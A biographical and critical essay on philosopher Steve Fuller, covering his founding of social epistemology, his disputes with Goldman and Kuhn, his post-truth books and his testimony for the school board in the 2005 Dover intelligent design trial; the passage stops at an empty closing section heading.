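# Steve Fuller: career and main ideas, from the critique of Thomas Kuhn to transhumanism

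## Education, university posts and the founding of social epistemology

Steve Fuller (born in New York City in 1959) is an American philosopher and sociologist of science who holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology at the University of Warwick. In the late 1980s he founded social epistemology, a research programme on how societies produce knowledge and how they ought to organise its production. People outside that field are more likely to know him as a critic of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, or as a witness for a Pennsylvania school district in a 2005 court case over intelligent design. Intelligent design is the claim that a designer explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. In his later books Fuller defends transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological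 limits of the human body and mind.

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how it differs from a belief that happens to be true, and what justifies someone in holding it. In the English-speaking world, epistemologists have long taken a single person weighing evidence alone as their standard case. History and philosophy of science, the discipline in which Fuller trained, compares philosophers' accounts of scientific method with what scientists did in the past. Science and technology studies (STS) uses history, sociology and philosophy to examine science and technology as social activities. Fuller has worked in all of these fields and criticizes most of them. He thinks epistemologists ignore the social facts about inquiry, while STS scholars have collected those facts but avoided saying how science should be run.

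### From Columbia to the Comte chair

Fuller took a BA in history and sociology at Columbia University in 1979, then an MPhil at Cambridge in 1981 and a PhD at the University of Pittsburgh in 1985, both in history and philosophy of science. This was a slightly unusual route into the philosophy of science. A reviewer of *The Knowledge Book*, his 2007 guide to key concepts, contrasted him with philosophers of science who began in a science and left because the laboratory or the mathematics put them off. The reviewer found Fuller's work much richer in history and sociology than most philosophers' and far more sophisticated philosophically than other sociologists'.

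His doctoral dissertation, "Bounded Rationality in Law and Science", examined the implications of Herbert Simon's ideas for political theory and the philosophy of science. Simon, an economist and psychologist, had attacked the textbook picture of a decision-maker who knows every option and can calculate the consequences of each. He argued that people have limited time, information and computing power, so they settle for something good enough, and their choice depends a good deal on which facts their organisation gives them. Applying this idea to laboratories and courts instead of firms leads to some of Fuller's later programme: if no scientist can survey all the evidence, then how a society divides up the work of inquiry will affect what it comes to know.

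He held assistant and associate professorships at the University of Colorado at Boulder, Virginia Tech and Pittsburgh, and moved to Britain in 1994 to take the chair in sociology and social policy at the University of Durham. In 1999 he became professor of sociology at Warwick. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Steve Fuller* lists two online conferences he ran for the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder of social science, on the public understanding of science (1998) and peer review in the social sciences (1999). *Steve Fuller*, a page from c:o/re, a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, lists a senior fellowship there from October 2021 to September 2022.

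Warwick appointed him to the Auguste Comte Chair in 2011. Comte (1798–1857) was the French philosopher who coined the word "sociology", and the University of Warwick's *Professor Steve Fuller appointed to Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology* explains the name by describing his sociology as very similar to today's social epistemology. The comparison has some basis, because Comte had a theory of how human knowledge develops, through theological and metaphysical stages to a scientific one, and wanted it to guide the reorganisation of society. But he also wanted a scientific elite to have great authority in the new order, which is nearly the opposite of Fuller's politics.

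The Royal Society of Arts made Fuller a Fellow in 1995, and Warwick awarded him a DLitt, a higher doctorate for published work, in 2007. He was president of the sociology section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 2008. The Academy of Social Sciences made him a Fellow in 2011, and the European Academy of Sciences and Arts made him a member in 2012.

Biographical notes differ on how many books Fuller has written, probably mostly because they were written in different years. On pages titled *Steve Fuller*, the Berggruen Institute gives "more than twenty", the London Interdisciplinary School gives 25, and the Institute of Art and Ideas gives over 25. The Lifeboat Foundation page lists eighteen with dates, from *Social Epistemology* in 1988 to *Humanity 2.0* in 2011. Nine more came out between 2013 and 2025, most recently *Media and the Power of Knowledge*, bringing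 the total to 27. That total includes a book he wrote with Veronika Lipinska and excludes a collection he co-edited in 1989.

### The journal, the book and an earlier claim to the name

In January 1987 Fuller launched a quarterly, *Social Epistemology*, with the publisher Taylor & Francis. In the same year the philosophy journal *Synthese* devoted an issue to the subject. Its seven papers included Fuller's "On Regulating What Is Known" and one by Alvin Goldman, the American philosopher who became the leading figure of a rival school of the same name. Fuller's book *Social Epistemology* appeared in 1988, and its second edition (2002) added a long new introduction on the programme's place in the history of philosophy.

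The University of Warwick notice states that Fuller "founded the first journal and published the first book on social epistemology", but librarians had already been using the term for more than thirty years. *Social Epistemology from Jesse Shera to Steve Fuller* (Zandonade, 2004) traces it to Jesse Shera, a library scientist at the University of Chicago, who used it in a paper for a 1950 conference. Shera usually credited the phrase to his colleague Margaret Egan.

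*Social epistemology*, an article in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), distinguishes an earlier and a later sense in which Shera used the term. In the conference paper, printed in 1951, Shera's point was that every scheme for classifying knowledge reflects the outlook of its age and the purposes of its users. A tree is an organism to a botanist and a source of income to a lumberman, and no single scheme captures what a tree "really" is. A joint paper by Egan and Shera in 1952 gave the term a more sociological meaning, and Shera later described the field as the study of how communicated thought is produced, circulated and used throughout a society. This later sense is much closer to what Fuller would do.

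Philosophers did not notice Shera's work on social epistemology, mainly, according to Zandonade, because he published it in library periodicals and nearly always as a few paragraphs within a larger topic. He did use the phrase in the title of a lecture printed in 1960, but that was also for librarians and students of semantics. In a 1996 survey article, Fuller admitted that he had not heard of Shera when he wrote the 1988 book, which he described as the first *philosophical* one explicitly devoted to social epistemology. With that qualification the claim is correct. The claim about the journal is also correct, since Shera produced lectures, articles and a chapter on the subject but neither a whole book nor a periodical. Fuller has since credited Shera freely. He opens *Information science* by calling Shera's version of information science the first discipline to bear the name "social epistemology",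 and he also starts his teaching notes, the University of Warwick's *Social epistemology*, with Shera.

The idea behind the name is older than either man. ISKO finds it in Hegel, Marx and the American pragmatist Charles Peirce, and quotes Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that cognition cannot be an individual process because there is more knowledge than any one person can hold.

### Fuller's question

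The *Synthese* article and the book open with the same question: "How should the pursuit of knowledge be organized", given that the many people who pursue it have roughly the same imperfect mental capacities, each work on a more or less well-defined body of knowledge, and vary in their access to one another's work?

The facts in the second half of the question call for empirical research into how people now produce knowledge, who gets to see whose results, and how the disciplines came to divide up their subject matter as they do. The "should" is normative, and it is Fuller's reason for asking the rest. Zandonade reports that in 1987 Fuller pictured the social epistemologist as an ideal policy-maker for knowledge. This policy-maker could design a division of labour likely to produce the kind of knowledge a society wants, or work out what kinds of knowledge would probably come from a division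 of labour to which the society is already committed.

Fuller sets scepticism aside by assuming that there are many inquirers and that they are making progress. He asks whether they would make better progress if their work were organised differently. He rejects outright the starting point of Descartes, with whom modern epistemology usually begins. Descartes first asked how he could be certain of anything at all, and only afterwards worked his way back to a world with other people in it.

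Fuller is not a systematic writer, and the reasoning behind his social epistemology is easier to follow in Collin's (2013) reconstruction in *Two Kinds of Social Epistemology*. On this account, thinking always happens in some material form, such as brains, books, computers, instruments, organisations and structures of power. Each form makes some kinds of thinking easier and others harder, and epistemologists can only find out which by empirical study. They then find that the forms that matter most are social, so epistemology has to be social too. The programme also aims to reform the institutions that produce knowledge. Fuller likes to compare traditional epistemology to an economics in which production uses up no resources.

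Fuller returns to the university more often than to any other institution. In Basbøll's *Epistemic convenience*, an interview, he calls it "a social technology for manufacturing knowledge as a public good". New research is esoteric at first and belongs in practice to the few people who can follow it. When it reaches undergraduates through courses and textbooks, people who had no part in making it can take it in directions the researchers never intended and may not like. Fuller complains that universities now have little incentive to bring research into undergraduate teaching, so it stays with the researchers, their clients and a few graduate students. His argument reflects social epistemology as he practises it, which describes how knowledge fails to spread and holds that it should.

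### Goldman's version

Goldman, by contrast, came to the social side of knowledge through reliabilism, of which he was a leading defender. This theory holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. A philosopher can apply this test to social processes as well as to eyesight and memory. The analytic school, which uses truth as its standard throughout, came to focus on when a person is justified in believing something on another's word, which of two disagreeing experts a layperson should trust, and when a group's belief is justified.

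Goldman also strictly limited the social epistemologist's role. In a 2004 passage that Collin quotes, Goldman compares social epistemology to civil engineering. An engineer can say how a bridge of a given design will behave under stress, but others decide whether to build it. Similarly, the social epistemologist traces how a practice affects who ends up believing which truths, and leaves society, or moral and political philosophy, to judge whether that outcome is good.

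This sounds rather like Fuller's policy-maker of 1987, who also reasons from "if a society wants this". The two programmes were perhaps closer at first than their later quarrels suggest. They differ over who may set the aims, and whether the social epistemologist can stay out of that decision. According to Collin, Fuller's basic commitment is to cognitive democracy, the view that nobody should have to live under a regime of knowledge to which they have not consented, and that any knowledge claimed to be true for everyone must be open to democratic control. Goldman asks which experts deserve trust, while Fuller asks what entitles experts to that kind of authority in the first place, and tends to answer that deferring to them is a form of authoritarianism. Given this difference, it is odd that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* lists Fuller's 1988 book beside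 Goldman's work as part of a "less-political perspective".

Fuller thinks that Goldman's neutrality is conservative in effect, because researchers who decline to judge leave things as they are. He also objects that a method that measures reliability can be applied only to existing institutions, not to possible new ones. Collin partly agrees, arguing that the engineer can stay out of policy because physics is a settled science, whereas social epistemology has hardly any settled theory. Social epistemologists must therefore choose which institutions to study and which theories to develop, and those choices involve views about what matters to society.

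But Collin then cites Karl Popper, a philosopher of science whom Fuller admires, against him. Popper warned against redesigning whole societies all at once, because nobody has the social science to predict the results, and recommended small changes that can be compared and corrected. If that holds for economies, it surely holds for universities and research systems. Fuller finds the patient comparison of existing arrangements timid, but it may be the only method anyone yet knows enough to use. He has no good answer to this as long as his policy-maker lacks a theory that can predict what a new division of labour will produce.

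Goldman's best-known charge against sociologists of science, including Fuller, was that they are "veriphobes", people who avoid the notion of truth. Fuller denies that the label fits him. Collin agrees with Fuller and sees the dispute over truth as a stand-in for the political one. Fuller's positive view, as he put it to Basbøll, is that "truth is simply knowledge universalised". He means that truth comes about gradually, as more people gain recognition as knowers and those who know lose their power over those who do not.

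### Is it epistemology?

The first book-length study of the programme was Francis Remedios's *Legitimizing Scientific Knowledge* (2003), which gave it a qualified defence. Remedios's second volume, written with Val Dusek, covers 2003 to 2017. In *On a Study of Steve Fuller*, Malapi-Nelson (2018) calls it the logical continuation of the first. Remedios organised the 2003 book around a question he drew from Kuhn, namely what makes scientific claims legitimate if science has no method that guarantees truth. He reads Fuller as giving an ethical and political answer, in which a community sets goals for science and then judges science by how well it meets them.

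A philosopher who reviewed the book replied that this changes the subject. In the reviewer's view, the lack of a guaranteed method shows only that scientists can be wrong, which few people deny, not that science has no special authority or that standards of evidence are no longer binding. The reviewer's main objection was that neither Fuller nor Remedios explains how goals set by a community would protect what makes a claim worth believing, such as consistency, fit with the evidence and success in prediction. The reviewer concluded that without such an explanation, the programme is epistemology in name only.

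Remedios anticipated the complaint in his book, answering that critics cannot simply assume the traditional notions of knowledge and justification because these are themselves contested. The reviewer found this answer weak, and it is, because a contested notion still needs a replacement that serves the same purpose. Fuller's account of truth does not provide one, since a whole population of fully recognised knowers can agree on something false, and we would want to be able to explain what had gone wrong.

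Twenty years later, an ISKO article reached a similar conclusion from the perspective of library science. It argues that Goldman's school is not properly social, because it treats knowledge from others as an addition to what individuals find out for themselves, and that Fuller's is not properly epistemological, because it contains no rules for inquiry. The article prefers to call Fuller's school "the science policy programme", a label the philosopher Martin Kusch gave it in 2002. It also questions Fuller's suggestion in *Social Epistemology* that trained bureaucrats may be better placed than any individual scientist to grasp what research adds up to, citing a 2006 study by Goodall which found that the best universities are led by the best researchers. That finding weakens Fuller's suggestion but doesn't refute it, because it bears on who should run a university more than on who can see the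 whole of science.

Kusch's label seems more accurate. Fuller's question about how to organise inquiry is a real one, and reliabilism does not answer it. But a reader who wants to know whether a particular scientific claim deserves belief will find much more in Fuller's work about who had the power to certify it than about the evidence.

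## The case against Thomas Kuhn, and the later books on post-truth

Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard in 1949 and then turned to the history of science. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), his short book on how scientific theories replace one another, has sold well over a million copies. People who have read no other philosophy of science usually know its phrase "paradigm shift". Fuller thinks the book's influence has been mostly harmful. He published an essay against it in 1992, a very large book in 2000 and a short one in 2003, and he makes much the same argument in his later books on post-truth.

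### Newton, light and two accounts of science

A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is the theory, methods and problems that a scientific community takes for granted at a given time. His main example is Newtonian mechanics, which physicists took for granted from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. In *Should Science Offer An Alternative to Evolution?*, an interview on the podcast Into the Impossible, Fuller explains the example through light, a problem that Newton had left unsolved. Physicists did not fault Newton for this. Because they agreed on his theory and on how to test a claim, they could also agree that light was the problem to work on. Kuhn called this normal science, meaning routine puzzle-solving that does not question the paradigm's foundations.

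Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, but experiments in the early nineteenth century persuaded most physicists that it was a wave. A wave seemed to need something to travel through, so they supposed that an invisible ether filled space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none. When such failures pile up, scientists begin to doubt the framework and not just their own skill. Kuhn called this a crisis, and it briefly opens the field to rival ideas. In the revolution that followed, Einstein did away with the ether and with Newton's absolute space and time. Max Planck, an established physicist who edited the main German journal, helped the newcomers get published and sometimes corrected their mathematics. The field soon closed to rivals again, and physicists began to train students in the new paradigm.

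Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher who spent much of his life in England, thought scientists should test all their assumptions, even the most basic, without waiting for a crisis. His *Logic of Scientific Discovery* came out in German in 1934 but in English only in 1959, three years before Kuhn's book. Popper held that successful predictions can never prove a theory, since the next observation may contradict it, but a failed prediction can refute it. He therefore wanted scientists to work out which results would count against a theory and look for them. In 1800, for example, this would have meant looking for places where Newton was wrong. Popper linked this ideal to Trotsky's phrase "permanent revolution".

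Kuhn and Popper also differ over whether scientists themselves must be replaced when a theory fails. Fuller (2013), in *Cincuenta años de Kuhn*, points out that on Kuhn's view few scientists change paradigm in mid-career, so a revolution needs a new generation. Popper thought that scientists could treat their theories as hypotheses and discard them when they fail.

### Fuller's argument

Fuller grants that Kuhn gave a fairly good account of establishment science. A Kuhnian science has only one paradigm at a time, and its members recognize each other by whether they have the right doctorate and publish in the right journals. Fuller calls this structure authoritarian and thinks it explains why Kuhn would not count the social sciences as sciences, since policymakers and sometimes the public have a say in what economists and sociologists do.

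He then disputes how much of history the description fits. He argues that universities did not regularly have natural science faculties that could train people to think alike until around the middle of the nineteenth century, and that Kuhn, writing in the 1960s, projected that arrangement back onto earlier centuries. The criticism is fair, because Kuhn's own main example, Newtonian physics, had lasted about 150 years before such training existed. But this is also a problem for Fuller. If physicists stuck with Newton's theory all that time without such training, something else must have kept them in agreement, perhaps simply that the theory worked. The historian Daniel Garber questions whether the description fits the seventeenth century either. He argues that several rival programmes replaced Aristotle's physics at once, rather than a single successor.

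Fuller says that where Kuhn's description of science does fit, it captures only average practice. In the Santa Barbara Independent's *Unusual Method*, an email interview, he contrasts this with Popper's interest in best practice, the occasions when scientists deliberately went against established opinion and opened up new lines of inquiry. He argues that if science were never more than a closed community working on its own puzzles, it would not deserve the authority modern societies give it. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument, because people trust science largely for its dependable results, and much of that dependability comes from the patient puzzle-solving that Fuller ranks as average.

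Fuller concludes from this that a philosopher of science has to say how inquiry should be organised, the question that defines his social epistemology. He also accuses Kuhn of having answered it without saying so. In a reply to his critics, Kuhn argued that scientists behave in certain ways, that these ways serve essential functions, and that scientists should go on much as they do unless some other way would serve those functions. Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science and one of those critics, suggested that this was ideology presented as history. Fuller agrees, and he thinks that most philosophers of science after Kuhn have moved from "is" to "ought" in the same way. But he gives too little weight to Kuhn's "unless", which allows for reform as long as the reformer proposes a better way.

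Fuller proposes thinking of science in terms of social movements. He calls a paradigm "nothing more than an arrested social movement" and wants open contention to be the normal condition of a science, with long stretches of agreement as the exception. In *Thomas Kuhn*, a 2003 review of the larger book, Berger complains that Fuller gives this reversal of Kuhn about ten of more than four hundred pages and never asks how anyone would bring it about.

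Fuller's favourite historical case, Ernst Mach, may be a better guide to what he wants. Leibniz and Berkeley had objected to Newton's absolute space and time, without success. In the 1880s Mach, a physicist turned philosopher, restated their objections in a critical history of mechanics. Einstein read it as a student, and he and others of his generation turned such objections into testable physics. So Fuller thinks historians and philosophers can serve scientists by reminding them of ideas that lost because they lacked money, champions or the right instruments. Kuhn held nearly the opposite view, that working scientists need a tidied-up history in which everything leads to the present. He compared this history to the rewritten past in Orwell's *1984*.

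### Conant's classroom and the Cold War

In *Thomas Kuhn: A Philosophical History for Our Times* (2000), Fuller tried to explain where Kuhn's picture of science came from. He had interviewed Kuhn and worked in the archives at Harvard and MIT. His answer centres on James Bryant Conant, the president of Harvard, who had helped run the American atomic bomb project. After the war Conant set up a general education course in science. Kuhn taught on it early in his career and later dedicated *Structure* to Conant.

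According to Fuller's *Thomas Kuhn*, the course was meant to calm Cold War unease about the future of science by drawing attention to its illustrious past. Historical cases could teach the students, who were future managers and politicians, how scientists think without dwelling on how much the bomb project had changed scientific work. Kuhn then built a general theory out of the same sort of material. *Practice makes... we are not sure* (Turney, 2000) quotes Fuller's verdict that *Structure* is "an exercise in wish fulfilment", because nearly all its examples come from European physical science before the First World War. Kuhn's picture of science was also politically convenient, since scientists chose their own puzzles, the government decided what the results were for, and neither had to answer for the whole.

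Fuller finds a second source for Kuhn's theory at Harvard in the 1930s, where the biochemist Lawrence Henderson ran a discussion circle on Vilfredo Pareto. Pareto, an Italian economist and sociologist, held that revolutions only replace one elite with another. Crane Brinton, a historian in the circle, developed a theory of political revolutions with stages much like Kuhn's, including a "crisis". Brinton's theory was an answer to Marx, and in it, as in Kuhn's, the upheaval begins and ends among insiders.

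Reviewers mostly accepted Fuller's history and argued about what followed from it. Turney, a lecturer in science studies, retold the Conant story without objection. *Thomas Kuhn’s best-selling philosophy*, a sociologist's review in Physics World, credited Fuller with plenty of evidence about Kuhn himself. Kuhn spent decades disowning his radical admirers, and the index of his 1978 book on black-body radiation has no entry for "paradigm" or "scientific revolution". Wray (2021), in *A Public Intellectual and a Private Scholar*, used unpublished lectures and letters from the 1950s to trace how Kuhn moved away from the political interests of his youth. This fits Fuller's claim reasonably well, since he presents Kuhn as an unwitting vehicle of the Cold War, not a propagandist.

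George Reisch, a historian who has worked on the same period, partly disagrees with Fuller. In 1947, while preparing to teach on Conant's course, Kuhn first saw how abruptly scientific concepts can change. Conant believed that knowledge grows continuously, so Kuhn did not get the most famous idea in his book from his patron. Fuller's case is stronger for the other half of Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists form a self-governing community that outsiders should leave alone.

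Even a perfect account of where a theory came from would not show that the theory is false. The Physics World reviewer studies the social pressures on physicists who argue about gravitational waves, and leaves aside the content of their arguments. Fuller had treated Kuhn the same way, and the reviewer reported feeling about as frustrated as the physicists must.

Physicists were harsher. Wilson (2001), in *Thomas Kuhn*, a review for *Physics Today*, judged that Fuller had too little experience of normal science to say much about scientific knowledge, and noted that Fuller's view of chemistry left out quantum mechanics. Turney, who admired the book, thought it underestimated what specialisation achieves. Both criticisms concern the same weakness. Fuller writes about normal science almost entirely as a way of controlling people, and says little about the centuries of mathematical work, which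 Wilson mentions, that made Newton's laws usable.

### *Kuhn vs. Popper* and its critics

Kuhn and Popper debated each other only once, in London in 1965. *Kuhn vs Popper* (Fuller, 2003) starts from that debate and reverses the reputations both men took from it. Readers in the 1960s took Kuhn for a radical because he used the word "revolution", while Popper came to seem a stern old rationalist laying down rules. Fuller argues that Popper was the democrat, because he wanted every authority in science to face criticism, and that Kuhn was the authoritarian. The book reached a wider audience than its predecessor. *Popular Science* made it book of the month, but *The Economist* found it not thorough enough to be convincing.

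Kuhn had already given the best reply to Popper, which was that scientists who kept reopening fundamental questions would never agree on enough to get through the detailed technical work. Fuller answers that we should free ourselves from this belief. He argues that people should only have to know a field's background and present research that its members can scrutinise in order to contribute, even if they aim to overturn what most members believe.

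That is a sensible rule for who may speak, but it doesn't quite answer Kuhn's point, which was about how most scientists should spend their time. The history of research on light tends to support Kuhn. Michelson and Morley's result was troubling because physicists had spent so long working out in detail what the ether should do. Mach's example supports Fuller, but one such critic was enough. A science could probably manage with many puzzle-solvers and a few well-protected critics, and neither Kuhn nor Popper described quite that arrangement.

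The philosopher Rupert Read attacked the book for setting up "a cartoon opposition of a fake 'Popper' to a fake 'Kuhn'". Read had a stake in the matter, since he and Sharrock had offered their own interpretation in *Kuhn*. It stresses Kuhn's detailed historical studies, and Read's Kuhn owes a good deal to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In a published reply, Fuller named this figure "Kuhnenstein" and called it largely an invention of academic philosophers. He preferred Popper, who argued in the open, to a sage whose remarks need expert interpreters. When the Santa Barbara Independent asked him about Read's charge, he said that Read was a prominent politician in the Green Party, which Fuller thought sceptical of science. Read's politics have no bearing on whether the charge is true. The "Kuhnenstein" reply is better, but it shows at most that Read's Kuhn is made up, and Fuller's could be made up as well.

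The sociologist Piet Strydom was much friendlier. In *Social epistemology or cognitive sociology?*, Strydom (2003) called the 2000 book a brilliant advance, but asked whether one text could have done all the damage Fuller blames on it. He wondered why Fuller did not discuss neoliberal politics and economics since the 1970s. He also doubted the proposal to replace paradigms with movements, because a public controversy involves a movement's opponents, the media and the watching public as much as the movement itself.

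Fuller's 2013 paper partly answers the first complaint by connecting Kuhn's ideas to institutions. He says that agencies such as the National Science Foundation were organised on the view that basic research must mature under the control of peers before anyone applies it. But the foundation dates from 1950, twelve years before *Structure*. Kuhn may have described that system flatteringly, but he can't have caused it, and Strydom seems to be right on this point.

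### Post-truth as a fight over the rules

By 2013 Fuller summed up his target as the assumption that one science means one paradigm, an assumption he had also opposed in an American courtroom. In *Post-Truth: Knowledge as a Power Game* (2018) he extended the argument to public life. The word "post-truth" had become fashionable in 2016 for politics in which emotion counts for more than fact. Most people who used it were complaining about Brexit or Donald Trump, but Fuller thinks the condition goes back to Plato.

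Fuller argues that people in a dispute compete both to win under the existing rules and to decide what the rules will be. He calls power over the rules "modal power", and Baxi's *Foxes v. Lions* quotes him defining it as "control over what can be true or false". It includes control over what people regard as possible or impossible. Fuller takes the figures of the lion and the fox from Pareto, whom he had also identified as an influence on Kuhn. Lions win by upholding the rules, while foxes change the rules without the lions realizing that the game is no longer the same.

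Fuller's books on post-truth restate his quarrel with Kuhn. He calls normal scientists lions, who work within a paradigm whose rules they have stopped noticing. Revolutionaries are foxes, who rewrite the textbooks once they have won and become lions themselves. Fuller wants to keep science open to more people. He compares the present to the Reformation, because laypeople now judge science for themselves much as Protestants read the Bible for themselves, and he calls the result "Protscience".

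Popper's influence on Fuller is somewhat weaker in the later books. Popper thought a test could count against a theory no matter who held power. In *Post-Truth*, Fuller describes truth as a brand name always in need of a product. He uses "foxes" for people who try to change the rules of the game, and it becomes hard to say what could show a fox to be mistaken other than being outmaneuvered by another fox.

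Baxi, a graduate student in philosophy, liked the book and found it clearer and more nuanced than most recent work on the subject, especially in treating post-truth as having a history inside universities as well as outside them. He mainly questioned the vocabulary. He could not see what "modal" adds to "power", and he thought some of the coinages had the academic stiffness that Fuller claims to detest.

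Omodeo, in *The Political and Intellectual Entanglements of Post-Truth*, finds almost nothing to like in the book, which he reads as a service to populists and corporations. He accuses Fuller of doubting experts selectively, denying special standing to those who speak on evolution or climate while calling critics of Silicon Valley "techno-illiterate". Some of the review is guilt by association, as when Omodeo makes much of Pareto's appeal to Mussolini. His best point concerns the 2009 earthquake that destroyed L'Aquila, where residents had trusted reassuring geologists and afterwards held them to account. Fuller commented that the residents had not taken the "Protestant" turn in their dealings with science. Omodeo asks whether they would have escaped if they had. They might have, if they had judged the danger better than the geologists did, but then being right about the earthquake would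 have saved them, and modal power has no bearing on that.

In *Back to the University's Future* (2023), Fuller argues for reviving the ideal of Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian reformer who wanted professors to combine teaching with research. The book develops Fuller's older complaint that too little research reaches undergraduates.

In *Media and the Power of Knowledge* (2025), Fuller writes that access to media and control over them have arguably done the most to shape the course of knowledge, from the spread of literacy to the internet. He reinterprets the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's division of media into "hot" and "cool" through Max Weber's contrast between prophets and priests. Prophets leave their listeners to complete the message, while priests expect them to conform to it. The textbook that Kuhn's physics student learns from is priestly in this sense, since it leaves out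 the losing side. Fuller has always sympathized with the prophets, and the media personalities he compares in the book include Socrates and Jesus, neither of whom left any writings.

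## Intelligent design and the break with science studies

By 2005, science and technology studies (STS) had its own journals and plenty of interest from policymakers, and by one count its best-known theorist, Bruno Latour, was the fifth most cited social scientist. In *Is STS Truly Revolutionary or Merely Revolting?*, Fuller (2005) granted this success but asked whether the field did any good. The paper began as a lecture at Virginia Tech, where he had once taught. In it, he compared STS to a cockroach for its ability to adapt to anything.

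Fuller's main complaint is about how STS researchers serve their clients. Someone who hires a Marxist to study her organisation will probably end up feeling guilty, whereas hiring an STS researcher leaves her feeling better informed about how it really works. But she often learns this at the expense of the people under study, who may have had some power only because nobody above them understood what they did. Whether that is a good result depends on who was stronger to begin with. Fuller thinks STS researchers avoid the question because they never know who might need their services next.

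He attributes this neutrality partly to the job market, because many people in STS work from contract to contract and cannot criticize anyone consistently without secure posts. He also blames a growing intolerance of error, which he thinks underlies the field's support for the precautionary principle, the rule that an innovation that might cause serious harm should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Fuller names no study that a client distorted, and relies on his experience of assessing scores of grant proposals, manuscripts and dissertations. The neutrality could also come from an honest doubt that sociologists are the right people to say who should win.

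The paper ends with a defence of human uniqueness. Fuller thinks Latour's actor-network theory gives less value to what only humans can do, because it spreads responsibility for events across people, animals and objects. He sees a similar tendency in Darwinian writers on human nature. He objects that they want to extend moral concern to other species when the gap between rich and poor shows that people have not yet extended it to all humans.

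### A witness for the school board

Within months Fuller was publicly judging science. On 18 October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, had voted six to three to make students aware of gaps in Darwin's theory and of other theories, including intelligent design. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), the district then required teachers, from January 2005, to read ninth-graders a statement that Darwin's theory was not a fact and that intelligent design was an alternative. Students could not ask questions about it, and teachers could not discuss it. Parents sued, arguing that the board was promoting religion, which the American constitution forbids public schools to do.

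Fuller testified for the board on 24 October 2005. According to the transcript, TalkOrigins Archive's *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, he said that intelligent design is science, not religion or creationism. He had in mind two of its proponents, Michael Behe and William Dembski. Behe, a biochemist, held that some structures in the cell are too complex for natural selection to have produced in the time available. Dembski, a mathematician, was looking for a formal test that would distinguish design from chance and from natural law.

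The parents' experts had told the court that scientists, as scientists, look only for natural causes, a rule that philosophers call methodological naturalism. Fuller thought this was historically wrong. Newton believed he was working out how God thinks, but people can use his laws without sharing that belief. Philosophers distinguish how someone comes up with an idea (the context of discovery) from how others test it (the context of justification). Fuller said they drew this distinction in the 1930s to answer Germans who rejected modern physics because Jews had developed it. In his view, a theory is scientific if people who do not share its author's beliefs can test it, however the author came up with it.

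The rest of his case was sociological. He argued that research was expensive and that the few reviewers who controlled funding usually gave it to people who had received it before. Fuller had long argued that Kuhn's rule of one paradigm at a time made bad policy, and he thought it governed biology. A new theory needs recruits, and he did not believe intelligent design would find any unless schools mentioned it. In *The Governance of Science* (2000) he had proposed a kind of affirmative action for disadvantaged theories, and he saw the Dover policy as a small step in that direction.

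He also questioned how much biologists need evolutionary theory. He cited the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who had searched the biology journals of 1989 for "evolution" and "natural selection" and found them in the abstracts and key words of no more than a tenth of the articles. Fuller concluded that evolution is mostly a common language for fields that have little else in common. But scientists seldom mention what they all take for granted, such as the fact that matter consists of atoms.

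Fuller's cross-examination, also in the TalkOrigins Archive, did not help the board's case. He told Witold Walczak, a lawyer for the parents, that evolution was the better explanation of life "at the moment". He agreed that Dembski had not shown that anyone designed life, and that intelligent design would not follow even if natural selection failed. He said it was too early to expect tests of intelligent design. At his deposition in June, he had said that the ban on classroom discussion "defeats the purpose" of the statement, but on the stand he called the policy better than nothing.

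Walczak then went through several theories that scientists had resisted for decades and later accepted, including plate tectonics, jumping genes and the bacterial cause of ulcers, which had just won its discoverers the Nobel Prize. None of these were taught to schoolchildren before scientists accepted them. Fuller answered that their supporters had held academic posts and could train students, and that they had not faced the same ideological hostility. His answer has some merit, but it is an argument for university posts and research grants, and a statement that fourteen-year-olds may not ask questions about seems unlikely to recruit anyone.

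### What the judge made of it

Judge John E. Jones III ruled against the board on 20 December 2005. He found that its members had acted from religious motives, as Cavanagh (2005) reported in *U.S. Judge Rules Intelligent Design Has No Place in Science Classrooms*, and that the policy was unconstitutional. *What the Dover Case Says* (2005), a summary on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolution, notes that Jones could probably have stopped there. But he wanted more support for his ruling, so he also decided that intelligent design is not science. One reason was that it permits supernatural causes, against ground rules that scientists have followed for centuries. Another was that the argument from complexity assumes that design must be right if evolution is wrong.

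At the deposition, a lawyer asked Fuller, the board's own witness, whether intelligent design aspires to change the ground rules of science, and he replied, "I think that's fair to say". When Walczak read this out in court, Fuller explained that he had meant only that scientists might use Dembski's test for design more widely. He said the real ground rule was testability, which would not change. Jones cited the admission without this explanation, alongside Behe's concession that a definition of science broad enough to include intelligent design would also include astrology.

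In his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, Jones draws on Fuller again when he connects intelligent design with creationism. In the last part of the TalkOrigins Archive transcript, Walczak has Fuller read a passage from a draft of *Of Pandas and People*, the textbook that the Dover statement recommended. The passage defines creation as the abrupt beginning of living things through an intelligent creator, with their fins or feathers already in place. Fuller agrees that this is a definition of special creation, which he takes to be the denial that species have a common ancestor. The published textbook has almost the same sentence, with "intelligent design" in place of "creation".

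Jones treated Fuller's explanation harshly, but he did not misread the theory. Fuller's own report to the court had said that intelligent design's "commitment to supernaturalism" did not make it unscientific. The two men therefore largely agreed that the theory would admit supernatural causes into science, but disagreed about whether science could accommodate them. Fuller has a reasonable case, because a claim about a supernatural cause can have consequences that anyone can check. But he also agreed that the theory's proponents gave no details about the designer, which leaves very little to check.

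### A fair run, and two books

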